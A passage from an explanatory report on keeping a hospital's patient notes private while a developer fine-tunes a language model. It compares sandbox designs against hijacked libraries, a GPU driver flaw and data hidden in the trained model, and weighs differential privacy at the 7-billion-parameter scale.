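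INTCC also trusts PyTorch, but a hijacked copy in its runtime would have no direct way to send the notes out. It could try to change the labels, since the label checker is a Python program in the same runtime. Raw notes might then pass through the checked exit, but they would go to the developer's controller, where the attacker would need more malware to collect them.

CITADEL++ protects best against a hijacked library, because the code that reads the notes and its libraries both run in the sandbox. But the service code is also written in Python, and Chen and colleagues build the sandbox's file system from the one the service code uses. If the two share a folder of installed packages, a malicious startup file like the one in LiteLLM would also run in the privileged service process. The hospital should insist that the two use separate package folders and that the service code use as few packages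 as possible.

NCCL is hard to sandbox strictly because its purpose is to send data between GPUs. The sandbox has to permit those connections for the GPUs to work together, but they also give a hijacked NCCL a path to the other servers, so someone has to check what it sends.

The GPU driver undermines all three designs, even when its supplier is honest. Code in CITADEL++'s sandbox has an ordinary account and access to a GPU, which is all an attacker needs to exploit the driver flaw CVE-2026-24187. Someone who took over the guest kernel this way could remove the sandbox's restrictions and read everything in the virtual machine.

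The hospital can reduce this risk by also blocking traffic outside the virtual machine, in the operator's network. A hijacked driver could then read the notes but not send them out, and the hardware would still keep the operator from reading them. Stealing the notes over the network would require both a malicious driver and a dishonest or careless operator. The block also has to cover the operator's storage, because the driver could otherwise write readable notes there for someone with a stolen cloud key to collect.

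A hijacker could still hide notes in the trained model, but would need a copy of the model or a way to query it to get them out. If only the hospital's own staff use the model, the attacker would first have to break in somewhere else. If the developer sells it to other hospitals or offers it online, that obstacle largely disappears, and the hospital needs differential privacy against hijacked libraries as much as against the developer.

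### Whether this works for current language models

The hospital's model has 7 billion parameters, and researchers have tested each part of a solution separately at about that size. INTCC ran with models of up to 8 billion parameters but leaves open how to release them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy and LoRA, but without a sandbox for malicious training code. CITADEL++ combines a sandbox with differential privacy, but its largest language model was more than 50 times smaller than the hospital's.

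Training a model from scratch with differential privacy is much further behind. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, entirely under an ε of 2. On standard benchmarks it performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

The hospital doesn't need to train a model from scratch, and it could avoid the NCCL problem by using a single GPU. With LoRA, the fixed weights take up 14 GB and the training state for the 20 million added weights takes up about 0.3 GB, which leaves most of an 80 GB GPU for the calculations. One GPU would take far longer than 16 to process a million notes, so the developer might have to train on a sample of them.
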